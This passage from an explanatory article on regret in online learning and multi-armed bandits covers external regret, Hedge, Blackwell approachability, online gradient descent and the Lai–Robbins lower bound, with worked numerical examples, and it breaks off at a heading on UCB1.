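# Why theoretical machine learning measures learners by regret, and how that choice shaped AI safety research

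## Repeated decisions and what regret measures

In machine learning theory, regret is the gap between what a learner earned over a series of decisions and what some benchmark would have earned on the same series. It is the usual measure of success in online learning, where a learner acts before seeing the data, gets some feedback, adjusts, and acts again. It is also the usual measure for bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In these problems, a gambler faces several machines and must play them to find out which pays best. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the bandit problem back to clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works. Websites now face much the same problem when they choose ads.

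The term "regret" comes from decision theory, where it names a quantity calculated by subtraction. According to the textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the quantity in 1951 under the name "loss", and the mathematician John Milnor seems to have suggested "regret" in the same year. Savage disliked the new name because it seemed "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea from a single decision to a repeated game, which is the form that learning theorists use.

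Regret also appears in theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers and users intend. A theorem holds in every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including those that nobody thought to test. One such theorem could be a bound on regret.

### The repeated decision problem

The learner acts in rounds $t = 1, 2, \ldots, T$, where the number of rounds $T$ is called the horizon. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $a_t$ from a set $A$, and the environment supplies a loss function $\ell_t$ that assigns every action a number, usually between 0 and 1. The learner incurs the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$ and finds out something about $\ell_t$ before the next round. Many papers use rewards instead of losses, in which case the learner aims for a large total rather than a small one and the signs flip.

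In this setting, the learner incurs a loss for each mistake as soon as it makes it, because there is no separate training period. In ordinary statistical learning, a model trains on one set of data and is then tested on another, and mistakes during training don't count against it.

The difficulty of the problem depends a good deal on what the learner finds out after each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives some everyday examples. An investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can look up in the evening how all the other stocks did. This is called full feedback, because the learner sees the loss of every action, including those it did not take. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. For example, a news site that shows a visitor one headline sees whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether they would have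 clicked on a different one. Other cases fall in between. A shop that sells a song at one price can infer that the customer would also have bought it for less.

Under bandit feedback, a learner sees only the outcome of the action it picks. If it always picks the action with the best record so far, it may never discover that another action is better. It therefore has to spend some rounds exploring, and it may incur large losses in those rounds. With full feedback, it doesn't need to explore because it sees the outcome of every action in every round.

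The other large difference is where the losses come from. In a random (or "stochastic") environment, each action has a fixed probability distribution of losses, and each round's loss is an independent draw from it, so past losses are a fair sample of future ones. In an adversarial environment, the theorist assumes only that losses stay within their range. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare this to a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round, possibly maliciously. The assumption is useful even when there is no actual opponent, because a guarantee against an adversary covers every possible sequence of losses, including those from stock prices, web traffic, and anything else that fits no tidy distribution.

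### From total loss to regret

A learner's total loss is not enough to judge how well it did. Orabona's textbook opens with a guessing game that illustrates this. In each round, an adversary picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, the learner guesses $x_t$, and the learner's loss is the squared error $(x_t - y_t)^2$. If the numbers are random draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, a player who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and expect a total loss of $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is about 8.3 over 100 rounds, and nobody can expect to do better. But if the adversary had picked 0.5 in every round, a loss of 8.3 would be very poor, because always guessing 0.5 would have given a loss of zero.

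So Orabona subtracts $\sigma^2 T$ from the learner's loss, which corrects for the difficulty of the sequence. The next step is the important one. In the random case $\sigma^2 T$ is also the expected loss of the best single guess, repeated in every round. That description still makes sense when the numbers are not random at all, and Orabona therefore drops the assumption about randomness and retains the subtraction. In general form:

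$$\text{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)$$

Here $u$ is the comparator, the action or strategy against which the theorist judges the learner. The commonest choice is whichever single action turned out best over the whole run:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{u \in A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)$$

This version is called external regret, which is what most authors mean by "regret" with no qualifier. The learner does not need to know the comparator, and could not, because nobody can identify the best fixed action until the run is over.

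*Minimax Theorem via No-Regret Learning*, from Zhao and de Raaij's Harvard lecture notes (2026), illustrates the arithmetic with a small example in which the learner has three actions and plays three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss of action B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Loss of action C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
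| The learner's choice | B | B | C | |
| The learner's loss | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Action A was the best fixed choice, with a total of 0.9, so the learner's regret is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, or 0.3 per round. A comparator that could switch actions would have played A, then C, then A again, for a total of 0.4. Against that comparator, the same choices by the learner would have a regret of 1.4.

Allowing the comparator to randomise makes no such difference. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics (2018)* point out that a fixed mixture of actions earns a weighted average of what those actions earn, which cannot exceed what the best of them earns.

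What theorists usually want from a learner is sublinear regret, meaning total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T} \le 0$$

In the number-guessing game, a learner can achieve this by guessing the average of all the numbers so far. Orabona proves that this rule's regret is at most $4 + 4\ln T$ on every sequence. That bound is about 22 after 100 rounds and about 59 after a million, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Researchers call such a learner "no-regret", which is slightly misleading because only the average has to vanish, and the total may keep rising forever. For actions with arbitrary bounded losses, the Hedge algorithm gives a comparable guarantee, with total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* calls it "an epic fail" when a learner's average regret stays above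 some positive constant however long the run is.

### Guessing red or blue

Regret has a simple definition, but it is easy to misread. *Should Have Known Better* (Recht, 2026), a blog post written for a graduate seminar, uses a game to try to clear up the confusion. One player writes down a sequence of reds and blues in advance and reveals one colour per round. The other player guesses each colour before seeing it and scores a point for every correct guess.

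If the game has 100 rounds, 50 red and 50 blue, a learner that tosses a fair coin each round can expect 50 correct guesses. The best fixed guess, red or blue, also gets 50. The learner's expected regret is therefore zero, which meets the standard of sublinear regret, yet its guesses are wrong half the time on average and give no information about the colours.

If the sequence instead has 70 reds and 30 blues, the coin-tosser guesses as before and still gets 50 right on average. "Always red" gets 70, so the expected regret rises to 20. If the proportions hold as the game gets longer, the expected regret is $0.2\,T$, which grows linearly because the coin-tosser never learns that red is more common.

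| Sequence | Learner | Expected correct guesses | Best fixed colour | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 red, 50 blue | Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 red, 30 blue | Tosses a coin | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 70 red, 30 blue | Always red | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 70 red, 30 blue | Always blue | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Red and blue alternate | Alternates in step | 100 | 50 | −50 |

The last row shows that regret can be negative, because a learner that spots a pattern can beat the best fixed colour by a wide margin. Low regret also does not mean a high score. A learner with 60 correct guesses on the 70/30 sequence has a regret of 10, but it outscored the coin-tosser whose regret on the even sequence was zero. Regret is relative to a comparator, so a regret figure means little unless we know which comparator was used and how well it did.

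Recht says people stumble here because the comparison changes two things at once. The imaginary player knows more than the learner because it sees the whole sequence, but it has fewer strategies because it must name one colour and stick to it. If it could switch colours, it would score 100 on any sequence, which no real learner could approach. The restriction makes the benchmark attainable, but whether people care about the resulting benchmark depends on the problem, and Recht is not sure they do in the colour game.

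In a random bandit problem the choice is much easier to defend. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 per play on average and another pays 0.5. No strategy, however clever, can expect to beat playing the better machine every time, so the best fixed action is also the best strategy there is. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best machine and $\mu(a)$ that of machine $a$, Slivkins defines regret as

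$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Each play of the worse machine adds 0.1 to regret. A gambler who plays it 200 times out of 1,000 has a regret of 20, which is the amount lost by not knowing which machine was better.

This formula uses the machines' true averages and ignores luck. If the colour sequence is random too, produced by fair coin tosses, then neither colour is better before the game starts, and every learner expects 50 points. But 100 tosses seldom split exactly evenly, so whichever colour comes up more often will score about 54 on average. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 4 against the best colour in hindsight, but zero against the best colour in expectation. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the second quantity pseudo-regret and prefer it for random environments, because no learner can control luck.

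A different ambiguity arises when the environment reacts to the learner. External regret compares the learner's loss with what another action would have lost, assuming the environment would have behaved the same way. If the casino owner adjusts the machines in response to the gambler's choices, a gambler who had stuck to one machine would have faced different payouts, so external regret doesn't measure how that gambler would actually have done. Policy regret, a later variant, accounts for how the environment would have reacted to the other actions.

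### When actions change the situation

In the model described so far, a choice affects only the current round. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms (2026)* calls this classical model "stateless" because after each round the learner faces the same set of actions in the same position as before. In many real decisions, a choice also changes the position from which the next one is made, as when a driver takes a wrong turn and has to continue from a different place.

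The standard model for such cases is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states and a set of actions. When the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a random reward whose average depends on $s$ and $a$, and it moves to a new state with probabilities that also depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret in an MDP as

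$$T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve. The comparator is now a whole policy. It is still the learner's performance during learning that counts, and not the quality of the policy it ends up with.

Consider a taxi driver waiting at a quiet rank, where each round brings in 0.1. The driver can instead spend one unpaid round driving to the airport, where each round brings in 1. Over 100 rounds a driver who never leaves the rank earns 10. The best long-run average is 1 per round, so the regret is 90. (Even a driver who leaves at once earns only 99 and has a regret of 1, but that small discrepancy does not grow with the horizon.)

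Regret could instead be measured by asking, at each place the driver actually was, whether another action would have earned more in that round. At the rank, waiting earns 0.1 and driving off earns nothing, so a driver who never leaves would have no regret. Jaksch and colleagues criticise an earlier definition of regret for much the same reason. That definition measured regret along the learner's own path through the states, and in the extreme case where only immediate reward counts, a learner could score perfectly without ever reaching the states with good rewards. Their definition compares the learner with the optimal policy along the path that policy would have taken.

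That stricter comparison requires an assumption about the MDP. A learner that does not know the MDP has to try things, and some of them will take it to bad states. If it can get back, it loses only a limited number of rounds. Jaksch and colleagues measure how long getting back can take by the MDP's diameter. This is the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) describes the assumption that the MDP is communicating as fairly standard in work on regret of this kind. The assumption excludes traps, which are bad states that a learner can enter and never leave. A single exploratory step into a trap could reduce the learner's reward in every remaining round.

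## The best fixed action in hindsight

External regret began as an answer to a question about repeated games. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example, counting a lost round as 1, a tie as ½ and a win as 0. Over 10,000 rounds, a player who picks each move a third of the time expects a total loss of 5,000, whatever the opponent does. In game theory, this is the recommended strategy against a perfect opponent, but many opponents are imperfect. If the opponent plays rock in 5,000 rounds and paper and scissors in 2,500 each, a player who always chose paper would have a total loss of only 3,750.

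The player doesn't know any of this in advance. They could assume the opponent draws every move from a fixed distribution and try to estimate it, but an opponent who notices can change habits. A bound on external regret needs no such assumption. Freund and Schapire's algorithm, Hedge, has an expected loss within 75 of the best fixed move over 10,000 rounds of this game, whatever the opponent plays, so its expected loss against the opponent who favours rock is at most 3,825. Hedge is also nearly as safe as the one-third strategy. The losses of the three moves average ½ in every round, so at least one fixed move must finish with a total of 5,000 or less, which keeps Hedge's expected loss to at most 5,075.

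### Playing against the past

The statistician James Hannan solved this problem in 1957. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) records how he came to it. As an army meteorologist in China during the Second World War, Hannan sometimes searched old records for days that resembled the current one and forecast whatever had happened next. Later, as a doctoral student, he worked with Herbert Robbins on problems in which a statistician faces many similar decisions and can pool the data from all of them. Robbins could handle the case where all the data arrive before the first decision. Hannan went on to solve a harder version for repeated games, where each decision can use only the data so far.

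The obvious strategy is to play whichever action would have done best against the opponent's past moves. Game theorists call this fictitious play, and machine learning researchers usually call it "follow the leader". Roth, in *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, shows that it can fail badly, using an example with two actions. In the first round, their losses are ½ and 0. After that, the second action has a loss of 1 in even rounds, the first has a loss of 1 in odd rounds, and the other action's loss is 0. The action with the lowest total loss so far is therefore always the one about to lose 1. A learner that starts with the first action loses 99.5 over 100 rounds, but would have lost only 49.5 by playing that action throughout.

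Any rule without randomness has the same weakness. The opponent can work out which action the rule will pick, give that action a loss of 1, and give all the others 0. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$. Only one action loses in each round, so the losses of all $N$ actions also add up to $T$, and the best action has lost at most $T/N$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 9,000. This is why *Conditional Universal Consistency* stresses that every rule with Hannan's guarantee must randomise at least some of the time. Randomising helps because the opponent, who may know the probabilities, has to fix the losses before the learner draws its action.

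Hannan's remedy was to smooth the record of past play before responding to it. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016) calls some such smoothing crucial. In the version that Roth analyses, the learner adds random noise to each action's total loss and then follows the leader. Roth proves that a learner who could include the current round's losses in the totals before choosing would have no regret. A real learner cannot do that, but those losses change each total by at most 1. If the noise ranges much more widely than that, the learner's choice has almost the same distribution as if the losses had been included.

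*Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game* (Chen, 1997) describes Hannan's benchmark as the best simple strategy for someone who knows how often the opponent made each move. According to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, Hannan's strategies approach this benchmark at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round, uniformly over everything the opponent might do, so total regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

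### Steering an average

David Blackwell reached the same guarantee in a different way. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) studies repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector, a list of numbers. The player wants the average payoff vector to approach some target set, whatever the opponent does.

*Mathematics of Machine Learning* (Rigollet and Forrow, 2015) describes a game in which one player picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, the other picks $z$, and the payoff is the pair $(a, z)$. The target is the set of pairs in which the two numbers are equal. No single $a$ hits that target against every $z$. But if the first player keeps copying the opponent's previous move, the two running totals contain almost the same numbers, so the two averages approach each other.

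Blackwell's theorem covers closed convex targets, where convex means that the set contains every point between any two of its points. The player can approach such a target if, for every move the opponent might make, some reply would put the payoff inside it. (A "move" here can be a random mixture.) The player therefore only needs a good reply to a known move, even though in the actual game the opponent's move is unknown. The strategy has three steps, which Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, sets out:

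1. Find the point of the target nearest to the average payoff so far.
2. Draw a boundary through that point, at right angles to the line from the average to the point. The whole target lies on or beyond this boundary.
3. Play a move whose expected payoff also lies on or beyond the boundary, whatever the opponent does. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that such a move exists.

The new payoff can still miss the target, but it cannot add to the error in the direction of the existing gap. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the average to the target after $t$ rounds, and let $D$ be the largest possible distance from a single payoff to the nearest point found in step 1. Much as in Pythagoras's theorem, the errors then combine as squares:

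$$t^2 d_t^2 \le (t-1)^2 d_{t-1}^2 + D^2$$

Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives $T^2 d_T^2 \le D^2 T$, so the distance is at most $D/\sqrt{T}$.

To get a regret bound, let the payoff vector have one component per action, equal to the learner's loss in that round minus the action's loss. The target is the set of vectors with no positive component. If the average vector approaches this set, the learner's average regret against every action goes to zero or below. Blackwell's strategy then reduces to regret matching, in which the learner adds up its regret against each action and plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If its total regrets against three actions are 6, 3 and −2, it plays the first with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3, and the third not at all.

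The rule works because of an identity that Sorin (2024) states as a lemma in *No-regret algorithms and games*. If a learner mixes its actions in certain proportions, the average of its expected regrets in that round, weighted by the same proportions, is zero, because this average compares the mixture with itself. The rule chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret totals, so the expected new regret is at right angles to the existing gap, as step 3 requires. For losses between 0 and 1, Farina bounds the rule's total regret by $\sqrt{NT}$.

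Hannan told his interviewers that he had not realised that Blackwell's theory applied to his own problem. Blackwell saw the connection later and published it.

### Voting with weights

For decades few people knew what was in Hannan's paper. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute this partly to its cryptic style and notation, and they mention two papers from the early 1990s that reinvented his kind of strategy without recognising it. Computer scientists encountered the problem while trying to combine predictions.

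Suppose 1,000 forecasters each predict every day whether it will rain. If one of them is never wrong, a learner can follow the majority vote of those who have made no mistakes so far. Each time the learner errs, at least half of the remaining forecasters were wrong and are eliminated, so the learner makes at most $\lfloor \log_2 1000 \rfloor = 9$ mistakes. This method, called the Halving Algorithm, fails if no forecaster is perfect, because it eventually eliminates everyone.

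Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, repaired it by reducing the weight of a bad forecaster gradually. All forecasters start with weight 1, and the learner follows the weighted majority. When the learner errs, it multiplies the weight of every forecaster who was wrong by a constant $\beta$ below 1. At least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so each mistake shrinks the total to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of what it was. The total also can't fall below the weight of the best forecaster, which is at least $\beta^{m}$ if that forecaster made $m$ mistakes. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, these two facts limit the learner's mistakes to

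$$2.41\,(m + \log_2 N)$$

If the best of the 1,000 forecasters is wrong 100 times, the learner is wrong at most 264 times. Littlestone and Warmuth assume nothing about the weather, so the bound holds for every possible sequence.

The multiplier 2.41 is a weakness because it lets regret grow in proportion to the best forecaster's mistakes. The multiplier falls towards 2 as $\beta$ approaches 1, but no deterministic rule can get it below 2. An opponent can make any such rule wrong every day, while if two forecasters always disagree, one of them is wrong on at most half of the days. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore also analysed a random version, in which the learner follows one forecaster drawn with probability proportional to its weight. The learner's long-run rate of mistakes can then come arbitrarily close to the best forecaster's.

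Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalised both Weighted Majority and Bayes' rule, which fits the same pattern because it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened. Freund and Schapire then extended the method to arbitrary bounded losses. They describe a gambler, tired of losing at the races, who splits a fixed stake among his friends to bet for him in each race, giving more to those who have done well. He wants to do nearly as well as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend from the start.

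### The Hedge algorithm and its bound

Hedge has $N$ actions, each with initial weight $w_1(i) = 1$, and a learning rate $\eta > 0$. Each round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The learner adds up the weights to get $W_t$ and draws action $i$ with probability $p_t(i) = w_t(i)/W_t$.
2. The learner sees the loss $\ell_t(i)$ of every action. (This is full feedback, and a bandit learner has to estimate the losses it doesn't see.)
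3. The learner updates every weight by the rule $w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$.

The three-round example with actions A, B and C from the Harvard lecture notes can show the arithmetic. With $\eta = 1$, the weights and probabilities at the start of each round are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.82, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.41, 0.41 |
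| Probabilities of A, B, C | 33%, 33%, 33% | 46%, 28%, 25% | 36%, 32%, 32% |
| Losses of A, B, C | 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Hedge's expected loss | 0.567 | 0.360 | 0.486 |

Hedge's total is 1.413. Action A lost 0.9, so the regret is 0.513.

The proof of the general bound refines the argument for Weighted Majority and tracks the total weight $W_t$, which mathematicians call a potential. If the learner loses a lot, the total weight must shrink a lot, but it can never be smaller than the weight of the best action.

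Write $\bar\ell_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$ for the learner's expected loss in round $t$. The update rule gives

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)} \le e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8}$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities that stay within an interval of length 1, so it depends on losses being bounded. If losses can be as large as $C$, the learner has to know $C$ beforehand and divide the losses by it before updating. As Roth notes, the final regret bound then becomes $C$ times larger.

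The starting total is $W_1 = N$. Multiplying the inequality over all $T$ rounds gives

$$W_{T+1} \le N \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}\Big)$$

For the other half of the proof, pick any action $u$ as the comparator. All weights are positive, so the total is at least the weight of $u$ alone:

$$W_{T+1} \ge w_{T+1}(u) = \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)\Big)$$

This line also assumes that the comparator is fixed. The weight of $u$ reflects the losses of $u$ in every round, so no single weight tracks the losses of a comparator that switches between actions. For that case, Littlestone and Warmuth have a variant that stops reducing a weight once it is a very small share of the total, so that a forecaster with a poor record can recover quickly. Their mistake bound then grows by a term of order $\log N$ for each switch.

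The other assumption is that the learner and comparator face the same losses, since the weight of $u$ depends on the losses of $u$ on the sequence that actually occurred. If the environment reacts to the learner, the inequality still holds but does not bound policy regret.

Now combine the two bounds on $W_{T+1}$, take logarithms and rearrange:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

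The first term is large if the learner adjusts its weights too slowly, and the second is large if it adjusts them too fast. They are equal when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and this choice gives the smallest sum. Since $u$ could be any action, the result also holds for the best one:

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.043, so an action that incurs the maximum loss of 1 loses about 4% of its weight. The total regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 a round. A learner that doesn't know $T$ can guess a horizon and restart with double the guess each time it reaches the horizon, which increases the regret bound by only a constant factor.

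This bound applies to the learner's expected loss, but its actual loss depends on its random draws. Sorin bounds the difference with a concentration inequality, which limits how likely a sum of random errors is to be large. In this example, a version for losses between 0 and 1 gives a 99% chance that the actual total loss exceeds the expected total by no more than about 152.

Freund and Schapire's own bound has a somewhat worse constant, giving 217 in the same example. But if the learner knows in advance that the best action will lose at most $\tilde L$ in total, the regret is at most $\sqrt{2 \tilde L \ln N} + \ln N$. With $\tilde L = 100$, that is about 24, even over 10,000 rounds.

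### What the logarithm bought

Hannan and Blackwell already had regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The new feature of the computer scientists' bounds was how slowly they grow with the number of actions. Here are the guarantees for Hedge and for regret matching after 10,000 rounds:

| Number of actions | Hedge, $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$ | Regret matching, $\sqrt{NT}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 3,162 |
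| 1,000,000 | 263 | 100,000 |

No learner can lose more than 10,000 in that time, so the last figure for regret matching is no guarantee. Hedge still has a useful bound with a million actions, which matters because the number of actions can grow very fast. For example, a driver who faces 20 successive choices between two roads has about a million possible routes.

Hedge's computing time does not improve in the same way, because the learner must update every weight in every round. Roth gives route-finding as an example where this is impractical. Following the leader with added noise needs only a method for finding the shortest route given fixed traffic, and such methods are fast.

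The logarithm can be smaller still if several actions do well. Littlestone and Warmuth show that when $k$ of the $N$ forecasters perform equally well, $\log(N/k)$ replaces $\log N$. Adding many near-copies of a good forecaster to the pool therefore does not increase the logarithm.

### Why no algorithm does much better

When fair coin tosses decided the colours in the guessing game, every learner had some expected regret against the luckier colour. The same argument limits every algorithm when there are more actions. Suppose a separate coin toss sets each action's loss to 0 or 1 in every round. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, every learner's expected loss is 5,000, and the luckiest action loses about 77 less on average. Every algorithm therefore has a regret of about 77 or more on at least one sequence of losses.

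Hedge's guarantee of 107 is not far above this. The luckiest action's advantage grows as $\sqrt{T}$, because the random fluctuations of a sum grow at that rate, and it approaches Hedge's guarantee of $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$ when $N$ and $T$ are both large. Freund and Schapire cite a similar lower bound by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, and conclude that nobody can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor in general.

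### Decisions from a continuous range

Many decisions involve choosing from a continuous range of options. A farmer who divides land between crops before knowing their prices, for example, can choose any proportions. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, mentions farm and factory production as examples of what researchers now call online convex optimisation. In each round, the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a convex set and then sees a convex loss function $\ell_t$. Convexity of the loss means that the loss at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of their losses. Kakade, in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, emphasises that the setting involves no statistical assumptions about the sequence of functions.

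Zinkevich's algorithm takes a small step downhill on the loss function just revealed, and if that leads outside the permitted set, it moves to the nearest point inside. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) summarises the result as regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best single decision.

The proof resembles the one for Hedge, with the squared distance to the comparator in place of the total weight. Let $g_t$ be the slope (gradient) of $\ell_t$ at $x_t$, and suppose its length never exceeds $G$. A step of size $\eta$ gives

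$$\|x_{t+1} - u\|^2 \le \|x_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (x_t - u) + \eta^2 G^2$$

By convexity, $g_t \cdot (x_t - u)$ is at least $\ell_t(x_t) - \ell_t(u)$, the learner's regret in that round. The learner therefore moves closer to $u$ whenever it does worse than $u$ by a clear margin. If no two points in the set are more than $D$ apart, summing over the rounds gives a regret of at most $D^2/(2\eta) + \eta G^2 T/2$, which is $DG\sqrt{T}$ for the best choice of $\eta$. The assumptions are the same as before, except that the slope is bounded instead of the losses.

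The learner doesn't need to randomise here, because it can choose a compromise. The opponent who defeats every deterministic rule does so by giving the learner's chosen action a high loss and all the others zero loss, but a convex loss function can't be high at a compromise and zero everywhere around it. Choosing from a list of actions fits the same framework if the learner's decision is the probabilities it gives to the actions. With $N$ actions and $T$ rounds, the regret bound for gradient descent is then $\sqrt{2NT}$, so Hedge has the better bound when there are many actions.

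Regret can be much lower when the losses are curved. *Online convex optimization at COLT* reports that in 2006 Hazan, Kalai, Kale and Agarwal achieved regret of order $\log T$ with a modified step, under conditions on the first and second derivatives of the losses. In the number-guessing game with squared errors, guessing the average of all past numbers amounts to following the leader, and its regret was also logarithmic. One more number hardly moves an average of many. In Roth's example, however, the losses have no curvature, and a single round was enough to switch the leader from one action to the other.

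## Regret when the learner must explore

Hedge and gradient descent rely on information about actions the learner didn't take. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to explore to get that information, as doctors do in the clinical trials that first motivated the bandit problem.

### Two treatments and two coins

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a compromise between splitting patients evenly and abandoning whichever treatment was behind. If the evidence so far gives a probability $P$ that the first treatment is better, the doctor should assign the next patient to it with probability $P$. Thompson justified the rule in *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935) by balancing two risks. If the doctor uses the first treatment with probability $f$, the risk of using it wrongly is $(1-P)f$, and the risk of wrongly using the second is $P(1-f)$. These risks are equal only when $f = P$. At $P = 0.9$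 they total 0.18. Always using the treatment that is more likely to be better would reduce the next patient's risk to 0.1, but the doctor would learn nothing more about the other treatment.

Calculating $P$ by hand was laborious, so Thompson used ball bearings. He put a white ball in a cardboard box for each trial of the first treatment and a black ball for each trial of the second, plus one extra of each colour, and shook them into a random line. If the treatments had failed $r$ and $r'$ times, he chose the first whenever white ball number $r+1$ came before black ball number $r'+1$. This happens with probability exactly $P$ if every failure rate was equally likely at the start. In four simulated runs of 40 patients, where one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, the worse one went to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, compared with 20 under an even split.

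*Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) posed the problem with two coins whose chances of heads are unknown. A player chooses which coin to toss each time and gets a dollar for each head. Robbins measured a rule for choosing coins by its average loss per toss "due to ignorance" of which coin is better. This average is the regret divided by the number of tosses.

One simple rule is to keep the same coin after heads and switch after tails. In the long run, this rule never loses more than 17.2 cents per toss, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50. But regret grows linearly under both rules. If the coins land heads 60% and 50% of the time, switching after tails loses 4.4 cents per toss, hardly better than the 5 cents for a random choice.

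Robbins also gave a rule with sublinear regret. The player reserves increasingly rare rounds for each coin in advance, such as rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for one coin and the round after each for the other. In all other rounds, the player tosses the coin with the better average so far. Both coins get unlimited trials, so the averages become accurate, while the reserved rounds become a negligible share of the total. Robbins left open how quickly the average loss could fall.

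### The least exploration a good learner can do

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found the best possible rate for random rewards. For a bandit whose actions have average rewards $\mu(a)$, the best being $\mu^*$, they proved that

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{R(T)}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\, \mu(a) < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu(a)}{I(a, a^*)}$$

Here $I(a, a^*)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of action $a$ and those of the best action. It measures how much evidence each play of $a$ provides, on average, that $a$ is not as good as the best action. For rewards of 0 or 1 with success rates $p$ and $q$, the formula is

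$$I = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.0204$. The coefficient of $\ln T$ is therefore $0.1/0.0204 \approx 4.9$. At $T = 10{,}000$ this comes to about 45, or some 450 plays of the worse arm. (The theorem concerns the limit, so 45 is a guide to the size of the regret at that horizon and not a strict minimum.)

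The theorem applies only to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, whatever the success rates are. Without that condition, a gambler who always plays the first machine would be a counterexample, because that gambler has no regret when the first machine is better.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the real world, the arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The other world differs only in that the second arm's average reward is slightly more than 0.6. A learner that does well everywhere must play the second arm almost all the time in the other world, so the chance that it plays that arm only a few hundred times there is nearly as small as $1/T$. But the learner can only tell the two worlds apart by playing the second arm. After $m$ plays of that arm, the results are typically about $e^{0.0204m}$ times as likely in the real world as in the other. If $m$ is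 clearly below $\ln T/0.0204$, that ratio is too small to offset a probability near $1/T$, so the learner is also unlikely to play the arm so rarely in the real world.

### Optimism and the UCB1 algorithm

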